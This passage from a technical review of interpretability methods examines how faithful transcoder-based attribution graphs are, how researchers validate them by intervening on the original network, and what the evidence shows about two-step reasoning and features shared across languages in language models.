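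The shortcut would produce this result, but a CLT that correctly merged repeated work would also move activity to earlier layers. The Gemma comparison has another weakness, because its CLT and per-layer transcoders came from different groups and may differ in more than their decoders.

In one case study, the per-layer graph and the CLT graph gave different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT License, a widely used software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features lead to that word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised information about the licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features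 in the CLT graph, where the features promoting "sell" connect mostly to features for individual words in the first two layers. A reader of that graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the text.

The verb features seem to be general. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same change had a similar effect on an invented licence.

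These results make it likely that Gemma uses something like the verb features, though 11 out of 20 is not a strong detection rate. They don't show that the CLT took a shortcut, since it may have failed to learn the features for some other reason, as one reader objected. The researchers also concede that the CLT could be right about this text and the per-layer transcoders could have added structure that isn't in Gemma.

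### When merging layers is reasonable

Ameisen and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem on the Copenhagen prompt, which calls for the answer "Denmark". In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. They say that if it occurs in the original network, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

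They chose the CLT anyway, because its shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. Someone who wants to know how the model got from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" may not care that it passed the information back and forth.

Merging sometimes loses nothing. Several layers may each compute part of the same feature from the same earlier information, as if they were one large MLP layer. A single feature that writes to all of those layers then describes the computation well, because there is no intermediate step to miss. Merging is misleading when a later layer depends on what an earlier one produced, as in the Boolean network.

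The two cases can look identical in a CLT graph. To tell them apart, researchers can block the connection between the layers in the original network. The later layer's contribution will survive if the layers were doing the same job in parallel, and disappear if the later layer was using the earlier one's result. This difference determines what the graph can show about whether a model works out an intermediate answer at all, as in the Dallas example.

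### Whether it is enough to behave alike on new inputs

In an online discussion of the Boolean network, a reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, where it might give different answers from the original network. He took faithfulness to mean behaving like the original on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers liked the test but disagreed with that definition. They replied that two systems could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so they would agree on every new input and still compute differently. The reader answered that he cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs.

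Which view is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone predicting how a model will respond to unusual prompts mainly needs a copy that responds the same way. But to check whether the model's written reasoning reflects its actual computation, they need a copy whose internal steps match the model's.

The two views are closer than they seem, because researchers also use graphs to predict the effects of changing a model's internal state, which is a kind of new input. The two multiplication methods agree on all products, but altering a number halfway through affects them differently. Models that compute in different steps can therefore behave differently when researchers intervene.

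### A language model with known parts

Hand-built networks don't process language, so it's unclear how far findings from them apply to language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model designed to have readable neurons. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the main version, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the output, which forces the neurons to specialise. One is active on words for loud noises, and another on the moral at the end of a story.

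The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, and researchers can check whether a transcoder finds them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a per-layer transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They then looked for the closest match to each neuron's output vector, using cosine similarity:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true vectors |
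|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better in every variation tested, including ones with the wrong number of active features. This is good evidence that learning to imitate a computation recovers more of a network's real parts than learning to describe its output.

But an error of 1% is far smaller than those reported for Anthropic's CLTs, and the features still matched the true vectors only partly. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this network's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of around 0.24. Olah's datapoint feature is a counterexample to Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that transcoders "cannot resort" to convenient but unfaithful solutions because they have to reproduce the layer's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues' test also covers one layer at a time, so it can't show whether a CLT would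 skip steps between layers.

In a second experiment with the same model, the researchers went in the opposite direction and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer with 8,192 specialised ones. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error of 7.8%, lower than that of either of Anthropic's largest CLTs, but almost none of its neurons matched an individual neuron in the original. Each had a mixture of roles that came mostly from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined features for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

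### Training layers that can be swapped in

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, tried to make a replacement more faithful by mixing its layers with the original's during training. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with a version of it that had received further training to reason at length. Instead of copying the second model's MLP layers in full, they trained transcoders to supply only the difference:

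MLP of the first model(x) + TC(x) ≈ MLP of the second model(x)

The replacement was also trained with a *bridging loss*. Each training step picks a random layer, runs one model up to that layer, and passes its internal state to the other model, which finishes the computation. This is done both from the original to the replacement and the other way around. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original's. It covers only the combinations with a single switch between models, out of the 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to combine original and replacement layers in a 28-layer model.

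Hu and colleagues trained another replacement without the bridging loss to test whether the loss mattered. Its internal states remained close to the original's by the usual measure of error, but its predictions were considerably worse when its layers were mixed with original ones. They worsened most when replacement layers performed the final part of the computation. With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer imitates its own counterpart and does not rely on later layers to correct its mistakes.

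This rules out one kind of unfaithfulness, in which layers work only together. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside a layer, because a datapoint feature that produces the right output would pass the test. Hu and colleagues also had an easier task than most, since they modelled only what the extra training had changed, with at most about ten active features per layer on average.

A bridging loss might discourage a CLT from skipping steps. In the Boolean example, if the original network ran the first layer and only the CLT's second-layer features ran after it, the answer i would be missing, because the CLT never uses those features. Hu and colleagues did not test this, because they used per-layer transcoders.

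### How many circuits can fit one behaviour

Even without a replacement model, a network's behaviour usually fits more than one explanation of its inner workings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Behaviour alone can't single out a circuit in that network, because many of its subnetworks must behave identically. With two inputs and one output, the network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Keeping or removing each connection gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subnetworks. But there are only four possible inputs, and so only 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign yes or no to them.

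Méloux and colleagues found many subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. A single subnetwork could also have several valid interpretations, in which the same neurons stand for different logical steps. For instance, one can compute XOR in either of these ways:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

If a and b are both true, the two intermediate results are both true in the first version and both false in the second, but the final answer is the same.

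A stricter test changes an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and compares the results. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each fitted several different groups of neurons. Interventions can therefore rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it is a problem that the explanations they counted disagree about what happens inside the network. Two explanations can differ and still be compatible if they answer different questions or give different amounts of detail, but these answer the same question at the same level of detail. One could still accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Someone who wants to know what the network actually does would need stricter criteria.

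Language models are much harder to search, but they also have to handle far more inputs, which rules out more candidates. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports, from measurements on real models, that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies how circuits change with reasonable choices of analysis, and a functional test in that paper showed that the circuits were not interchangeable. Further tests could therefore separate at least some competing explanations. But the choice of test also matters, because in one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and resampling their activations led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

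## Testing a graph by intervening on the original network

Researchers test whether a graph describes the original network by changing something inside that network and checking whether the effects match the graph. If features for "Digital" help produce the answer "DAG" in the graph, suppressing them in the original network should make "DAG" less likely.

### Suppressing a feature that the original network doesn't have

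The original network has no transcoder features to switch off, but researchers can change the outputs of its MLP layers. They run the network on the prompt, use the transcoder to measure how active a feature is, and calculate what that feature contributes to each layer's output. They then run the network again with the contribution changed. In effect, they set the layer's output to

patched output = recorded output + (M − 1) × activation × decoder vector

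M is the steering factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and −1 reverses its sign. If a feature contributes 2 to a number in the output, a factor of 0 lowers that number by 2 and a factor of −1 lowers it by 4. To inject an inactive feature, researchers add its decoder vector multiplied by an activation they choose. The library by Hanna and colleagues lets anyone run these interventions on small open models.

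Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to several layers, which complicates the procedure. Ameisen and colleagues point out that adjusting each layer's output as the network runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3, and layer 3 produces its 1 only in response to layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 removes both contributions, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 leaves that layer's contribution at −1 instead of 0.

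*Constrained patching* avoids this. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, calculates all the patched outputs in advance from the recorded run, and holds the MLP layers in the range to those values. In the example, both contributions become 0. The MLP layers after the range run normally and can respond to the change. Attention patterns stay as recorded, so the experiment can't detect effects that work by changing what the heads attend to.

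*Iterative patching* lets the effects of a change spread within the range. Researchers change one feature, recompute the features that read from the affected layers, and pass the resulting state back to the original network at the end of the range. The effects inside the range are only the replacement model's predictions, and errors can build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the state. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

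### Which predictions can fail

Suppose a graph shows feature A in layer 1 activating feature B in layer 4, B activating feature C in layer 8, and C promoting the output. Researchers patch A's contributions to layers 1 to 3, so B receives its recorded input plus the change in what A writes. If the arrow from A to B has a weight of 0.8, a steering factor of −1 changes A's contribution from 0.8 to −0.8, which lowers B's input by 1.6.

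This result is almost guaranteed, because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues write that researchers get such direct effects "for free" when attention is frozen. The transcoder calculates B's activation from the network's state, so a drop in B doesn't show that the original network uses anything like B.

The prediction for C can fail, because C's input depends on how the original MLP layers 4 to 7 respond to the changed state. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why features after the patched range can behave differently than the graph predicts. Mechanisms that the graph missed may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect may not exist in the original network. They consider the model's output the most important evidence, because it is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on how the transcoder measures features.

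The range of patched layers therefore determines what an experiment tests. If the researchers had patched layers 1 to 7, the MLP layers between B and C could not have responded to the drop in B, and C would have reflected only A's direct effect.

One experiment used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

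### Two paths to 36 + 59

The most detailed test uses the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. The graph has a path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the rough-size path, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision, and the three together lead to features for 95.

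The feature for the combination of 6 and 9 is what Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table feature. Some step of this kind is necessary, because a feature only adds up what it receives and compares the total with a threshold. Let u be the input from the first number and v the input from the second. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

u(1) + v(4) > threshold

u(2) + v(3) > threshold

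Adding these lines and regrouping the terms gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2 × threshold

At least one bracket must exceed the threshold, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Neurons have the same limitation, so the original network probably needs an intermediate step too.

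Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original value and recorded what changed:

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens, the rough-size path stays mostly intact, and the answer becomes 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The same paths respond in the same way, and the answer becomes 91 |
| "Near 30" or "near 59" | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path stays intact |
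| The combination of 6 and 9 | The model spreads its answer over a range of about 5 |
| Sums ending in 95 | The model spreads its answer over a wider range |

The model might have answered 98 with the 6 suppressed because it used the remaining 9 twice, but this explanation doesn't fit its answer when the 9 was suppressed. Using the 9 twice would give a final 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, and the rough-size path would supply the 9 in front. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues say that such numerology should be "taken with a grain of salt".

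The separation of the two paths is better supported. The drop in the combination feature was almost automatic, because the "ends in 6" features feed into it directly, but the later drops and the new answers could have turned out differently. If the original network had used the last digits to work out the rough size, suppressing the "ends in 6" features could also have moved the answer out of the nineties. The result broadly agrees with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied individual neurons and found that language models add by combining several rough rules.

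### Checking labels against 10,000 sums

Addition also lets researchers check a feature's label on every problem that adds two numbers below 100, since there are only 10,000 of them. For each feature, they draw a grid with one number along each side and mark the pairs that activate the feature. A feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line, while a feature for particular last digits produces a regular pattern of dots.

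The grids showed that the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 does not respond to every sum ending in 5, although the researchers had first thought it did. They also had trouble using passages alone to tell apart rough-size features with different ranges. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, possibly because those numbers were common in the text.

A successful intervention can confirm that a feature matters on a prompt even when the feature's label is wrong. For example, intervening on 36 + 59 would not have exposed the mistake about sums ending in 5. Under either label, the feature should be active on this prompt, and suppressing it should disturb the last digit. The labels imply different activity on 37 + 58, which also equals 95 but has no number ending in 6 or 9.

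### How well graphs predict effects in general

Case studies test a few arrows that researchers found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests.

The first test checked whether a feature's influence score predicts how much the output changes when the feature is removed. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in turn and used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct arrow to the output, and then by how active the feature had been. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning a graph.

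For the second test, the researchers again removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts, patching three layers starting from the feature's own, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. It would be 1 if pairs of features with more influence always had larger effects, and 0 if the rankings by influence and by effect were unrelated. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

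This is good evidence that graphs identify which features matter to one another, but it has two weaknesses. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it only with the size of each change, not its direction. If the graph showed one feature exciting another when it actually suppressed it, the prediction could still count as a success. The correlation also includes pairs of features for which constrained patching nearly guarantees the direct effect, so it may be lower for the predictions that could fail.

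The third test compared the local replacement model with the original network as a whole. The researchers made the same small change in both and measured how each one's internal state changed at later layers. They changed an earlier feature, pushed the state along a feature's encoder vector, or pushed it in a random direction. They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic of the three.

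One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If c is the cosine similarity and r is the size of the predicted change divided by the size of the true one, then

normalised squared error = r² − 2rc + 1

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this gives 1 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.4. The reported figures are approximate averages, but they suggest that the predicted changes had roughly the right size and direction.

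Agreement was much worse many layers later. The predicted change gradually drifted from the true direction, and errors in its size could become "catastrophically" large, especially with larger CLTs. If the predicted change is three times too large and c is still 0.8, the error is 9 − 4.8 + 1 = 5.2, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible, because the local model can't adjust when its state grows.

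Per-layer transcoders did about as well overall. They had lower squared error one layer after the change, but their errors built up slightly faster over later layers in the largest versions. The researchers froze attention in the original network for these comparisons, so the results leave out any disagreement caused by changes in attention.

These results seem to conflict with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies typically check only whether a group of features becomes more or less active, while this test compares the whole internal state. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse", and say that ideally one could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

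### Choosing the strength, the layer and the group

The strength of an intervention is one of several choices researchers make that can help it succeed. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output, and they often injected features at activations well above typical values. They call the choice of strength somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that they need stronger interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

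Suppose the network's signal for "Texas" has a strength of 1, and the features a researcher has found account for 0.6 of it. Setting those features to zero leaves 0.4, which may be enough for the network to give its usual answer. Multiplying them by −1 instead subtracts another 0.6 and leaves −0.2. If the features had captured the whole signal, multiplying by −1 would have left −1, which the network might never reach by itself. The researcher usually doesn't know whether the features capture all of the signal or only part of it.

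A weak effect can also reflect how the researchers grouped the features. In the "DAG" case, one supernode promotes words whose second letter is A. Suppressing it at a factor of −1 barely affected the answer, but a factor of −5 changed it. This supernode contained only one feature, while others contained six, and it affected the answer mainly through another supernode.

Constrained patching also requires choosing a range of layers. Extending the range captures more of what the feature writes to later layers, but it also prevents more of the later features from responding. The features for "Analytics" affect "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected their effect to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended past it. For each supernode in this case study, they used the range that reduced the answer's score most.

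Reporting the largest of several effects exaggerates the typical effect size, but it has less influence on which other features respond and which wrong answer the model gives. A drop in the score for 95 would therefore be weak evidence by itself. Choosing the largest effect doesn't as easily explain why the answer's last digit changed but its rough size did not.

Researchers change features in groups because a single feature is often only part of one component of the mechanism. A successful group experiment doesn't show that every feature in the group matters, or that the arrows between individual features are right. Lindsey and colleagues limited one source of bias by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects. They also tried to select their case studies before running the validation experiments. They could still adjust the strength and layer of the interventions.

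### What random features can do

If strong interventions can disrupt a network in many ways, researchers need to know what happens when they change unrelated features. Birardi and Paulo tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with about 2.5 million features. The figures here come from the June 2026 revision of their paper, which first appeared in November 2025.

Researchers tried to replace one answer with another in four kinds of factual question, such as the capital of the state containing a given city, by suppressing features for the original subject and amplifying features for the new one. They let attention change in response to these interventions, so even direct effects were not guaranteed.

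Each random control used the same number of features in each layer as the labelled intervention, but drew them from outside all the groups related to the question. A second control used the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled features. Birardi and Paulo searched for the best steering strength in every condition. The table shows how often the new answer appeared:

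| Question | All labelled groups | Best combination of labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The second column of results favours the labelled features because it takes the best of seven combinations for each swap, while the random condition took the best of three draws and the most influential features had only one set. The first column gives the fairest comparison with the most influential features, because the labelled features also had one set there. The labelled features still did better on every kind of question, though the difference for painters is small and the control using the most influential features covered only 56 of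 the 90 swaps.

The random figures for state capitals aren't entirely consistent. The best-of-three figure is lower than the 4.6% success rate the paper gives elsewhere for single random draws at the default strength. The best of three draws can't do worse than the average draw under the same scoring, so Birardi and Paulo may have scored the two figures differently. Both are far below the labelled result.

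The researchers also tested whether the labels matter. For swaps that should produce Austin, they kept a set of hand-picked features but shuffled the labels that determined which ones to use together. The features worked for 38 of 49 other states with the correct labels and for none with shuffled labels. They tried the same seven kinds of combination with the shuffled labels and searched for the best strength, so extra attempts can't explain the success of the correct labels.

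Random features were much better at removing the original answer. For state capitals, they removed it in 83.4% of trials at the default strength, compared with 92.8% for the labelled features. For the other three kinds of question, they did so more often than the labelled features. Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing an answer is easy but steering the model to a particular new one is hard.

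This result matters for experiments that only suppress features, because an intervention may remove the right answer just by disrupting the network. But these random interventions also amplified some features up to twentyfold, so the result doesn't show how often suppression alone would remove an answer. It is still a good reason to run random controls in suppression experiments and to pay attention to which features and answers change.

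Stronger steering is not always more effective. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, most successful strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. In swaps towards Oklahoma, a strength of 20 often made the model begin its answer with a fragment of code, while a strength of 5 could produce the correct capital, Oklahoma City. Strengths of 50 to 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes.

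*DifFRACT* uses another control in a test on image generators. The researchers tried to override a generator's bias towards a particular colour for an object, using either features chosen from an attribution graph or features that tend to be active together. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the features from the graph corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often. This is a stricter test than a comparison with random features, because features that are active together are likely to be related to the same content.

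### Necessity, sufficiency and the path in between

A successful intervention may not confirm the whole graph. Suppressing features tests whether they are necessary for an answer, while inserting them into another run tests whether they are sufficient to produce it.

*Attribution Patching*, a post about faster ways to run such experiments, describes a common test of sufficiency. Researchers run a model on two prompts that ideally differ in one key detail, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and see which are enough to change the answer. For the sum 36 + 59, they could copy the last-digit features from 37 + 59 and check whether the model answers 96. If it did, the features would be sufficient only with the rest of the network running as usual. If the answer changes only when researchers amplify the features sevenfold, the experiment shows that the network can reach the answer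 this way, but not that the features are sufficient at their normal strength.

A feature can matter even if it fails a test of necessity. Two paths may each be strong enough to produce the answer, so removing just one doesn't change it. Other parts of the network may also become active and compensate for the loss. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms working in parallel, so they consider necessity too strict a requirement.

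Neither test establishes the path between a feature and the output. Suppressing feature A may change the answer without acting through B, the intermediate feature shown in the graph. Researchers can test this by suppressing A while preventing the part of the network that contains B from responding to the change. If the answer no longer changes, the effect must have passed through that part.

Extending the range in constrained patching similarly prevents the MLP layers in the range from responding to the change. If this weakens the effect of the "Analytics" features on "DAG", at least part of the effect normally passes through those layers. But that result doesn't show that the layers use the particular features in the graph. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms could pass even a detailed intervention test on the same small network.

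The same uncertainty applies to 36 + 59. Suppressing the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 disturbed the answer, so the original network appears to depend on what that feature writes. The network may produce that information in a single step, as the CLT does, or over several layers that the CLT has merged into one feature.

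## Evidence for two-step reasoning and for features shared across languages

In two of the best-known claims from attribution graphs, the network uses an abstract concept to get from the prompt to the answer. One is that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out "Texas" before it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The other is that Haiku uses largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

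### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have identified the state and then recalled its capital, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

The graph has a path for each possibility. On the two-step path, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The two lines meet in a group that promotes saying "Austin":

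Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

Other arrows run straight from Dallas features to Austin features. The Dallas features therefore affect the Austin features both directly and through an intermediate, and both effects push the same way. Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt and also uses a shortcut.

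The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital". The model named the capitals of other states instead. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

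The model's answers are better evidence than these drops in activation, because the way researchers patch features almost guaranteed some of the drops. A general disruption could also have removed "Austin", but it would be less likely to leave the model still naming state capitals and getting only the state wrong. The results suggest that Haiku handles "which state" and "name a capital" separately.

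### Replacing Texas with California

If Haiku gets to Austin through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

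This answer came from the original network, so it is much stronger evidence than the graph. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a transcoder that misrepresented the original computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear when researchers test them. They treat the Dallas case as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but note that the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that Haiku can use what those features write as information about California, but not that Haiku itself stores the state in the same units.

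The swap also doesn't show how much Haiku originally relied on its Texas features. Even if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, it would still need a way to answer ordinary questions about the capital of California, and a strong California signal might trigger that mechanism. The researchers left the Dallas features in place during the swap, so any direct path still promoted "Austin" but was outweighed. But they chose the strength of the injection, so the result doesn't show how the two paths normally compare.

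Swaps with other places also worked, though some needed a stronger injection when the new features didn't represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. Birardi and Paulo's swaps on Gemma-2-2B worked for most of the states they tried, which also suggests that the result didn't depend on choosing California.

### What a visible middle step is worth

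The Dallas graph includes Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. This step is more convincing because a CLT might be expected to skip it, connecting Dallas directly to Austin even if the original network goes through Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found shortcuts of this kind in a small network.

The arrow from Texas to "say Austin" is the important evidence for two-step reasoning. Without it, active Texas features would show only that Haiku represents Texas, which is unsurprising in a sentence about Dallas. The CLT for the small network also had features for the intermediate values, but they didn't lead to the answer.

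The arrow could be misleading too. Text about state capitals often names the state, so a CLT is likely to learn a "say Austin" feature that responds to Texas features. If Texas features are active on the Dallas prompt, they will help activate that feature in the replacement model even if Haiku answers from memory, so the graph has to be checked with the interventions.

A visible middle step is still better evidence than a missing one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a graph shows the Texas arrow 50% of the time when the network uses Texas and 10% of the time when it doesn't. For someone who starts out undecided, the probability that the network uses Texas becomes

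Arrow present: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

Arrow missing: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

The same flaw may also exaggerate the direct path. If Haiku's later layers turn Texas into Austin, training may have stored part of their output in the decoders of early Dallas features. Suppose the graph attributes 0.7 of the push towards "Austin" to Texas and 0.3 to the direct path. If 0.2 of the total push is assigned to the direct path but goes through Texas in Haiku, the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

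Part of the direct path may well be real, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar graph for Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". There, Texas features lead to "say Austin" features, and other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. The open library's first release used per-layer transcoders. If these produced the Gemma graph, its direct paths can't be due to a CLT's extra decoders.

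Researchers could measure the direct path by removing the information about Texas from the original network, recomputing the later layers, and checking how much of the probability of "Austin" remains.

### Two-step reasoning without a transcoder

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the Dallas case using a network's own neurons. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each question, they kept the neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

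On the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Anthropic's graph, which Arora and colleagues call striking because both the model and the units of analysis are different. But they knew Anthropic's result when they selected the 23 neurons from the 257, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The labels are also imprecise, since one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

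Their interventions are more convincing. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states, so the remaining Dallas information was not enough to keep "Austin" in first place. This suggests the direct path is weak, at least in Llama. But the researchers chose each group's strength from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activation, and a negative setting can do more than remove the information about Texas.

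They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The question never mentions Texas, so Llama itself, not a transcoder, must have identified the state. Like ordinary attribution graphs, the method has the weakness of treating attention patterns as fixed when it traces neurons.

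Researchers found signs of two-step reasoning before attribution graphs existed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named", where the model has to identify Stevie Wonder first. It reports evidence that a two-step pathway exists, but says it may not be the main one behind the answer. The direct arrows in the Dallas graph raise the same possibility.

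*Hopping Too Late* (2024) located the steps within the network using Patchscopes, a technique that uses a language model to translate its own internal states into words. In a prompt about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the early layers formed a representation of John Lennon at the song's title. The middle layers carried information to the end of the prompt, and the later layers produced Yoko Ono.

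*CaKE* (2025) reports the closest counterpart to the Sacramento swap. Without using a transcoder, it replaces a model's representation of the middle entity at the last token with that of another entity. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer changed accordingly in more than 80% of cases. This supports the two-step account across many questions instead of one well-chosen example. The intervention is cruder than changing a few features, though, because an internal state can contain more than the entity's identity.

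Together, these experiments make it very likely that language models can answer such questions through an intermediate concept. They don't show that a model always does so when it knows both facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models learned to look up the intermediate entities of longer chains layer by layer, but only with a lot of training data.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. Throughout training, the researchers took a two-step question and replaced the model's representation of the middle entity with its representation of the same entity from a single-fact prompt. The results support the idea that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity become more alike across contexts. A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and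 that the capital of Texas is Austin, but if it represents Texas differently in the two facts, the second step can't use the result of the first.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The claim about languages also depends on a common representation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the English prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' and its French and Chinese translations. They describe the computation as having three parts: an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language.

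In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features that promote saying "large". Separate features identify the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and help select the word for "large" in that language.

The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) are active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appear in all three pruned graphs. The counts can differ because a feature can be active on a prompt without having much influence on the answer.

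Part of the gap could come from pruning. If all 20 features mattered in every language, but each had an independent 80% chance of surviving the pruning of each graph, about 10 (20 × 0.8³) would survive in all three. The gap could also mean that Haiku relies on partly different features in each language. But feature splitting could hide some of the sharing by giving one concept separate features in different languages. The researchers counted only features in groups that already looked multilingual, so the 74% doesn't estimate how much of Haiku is multilingual.

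### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

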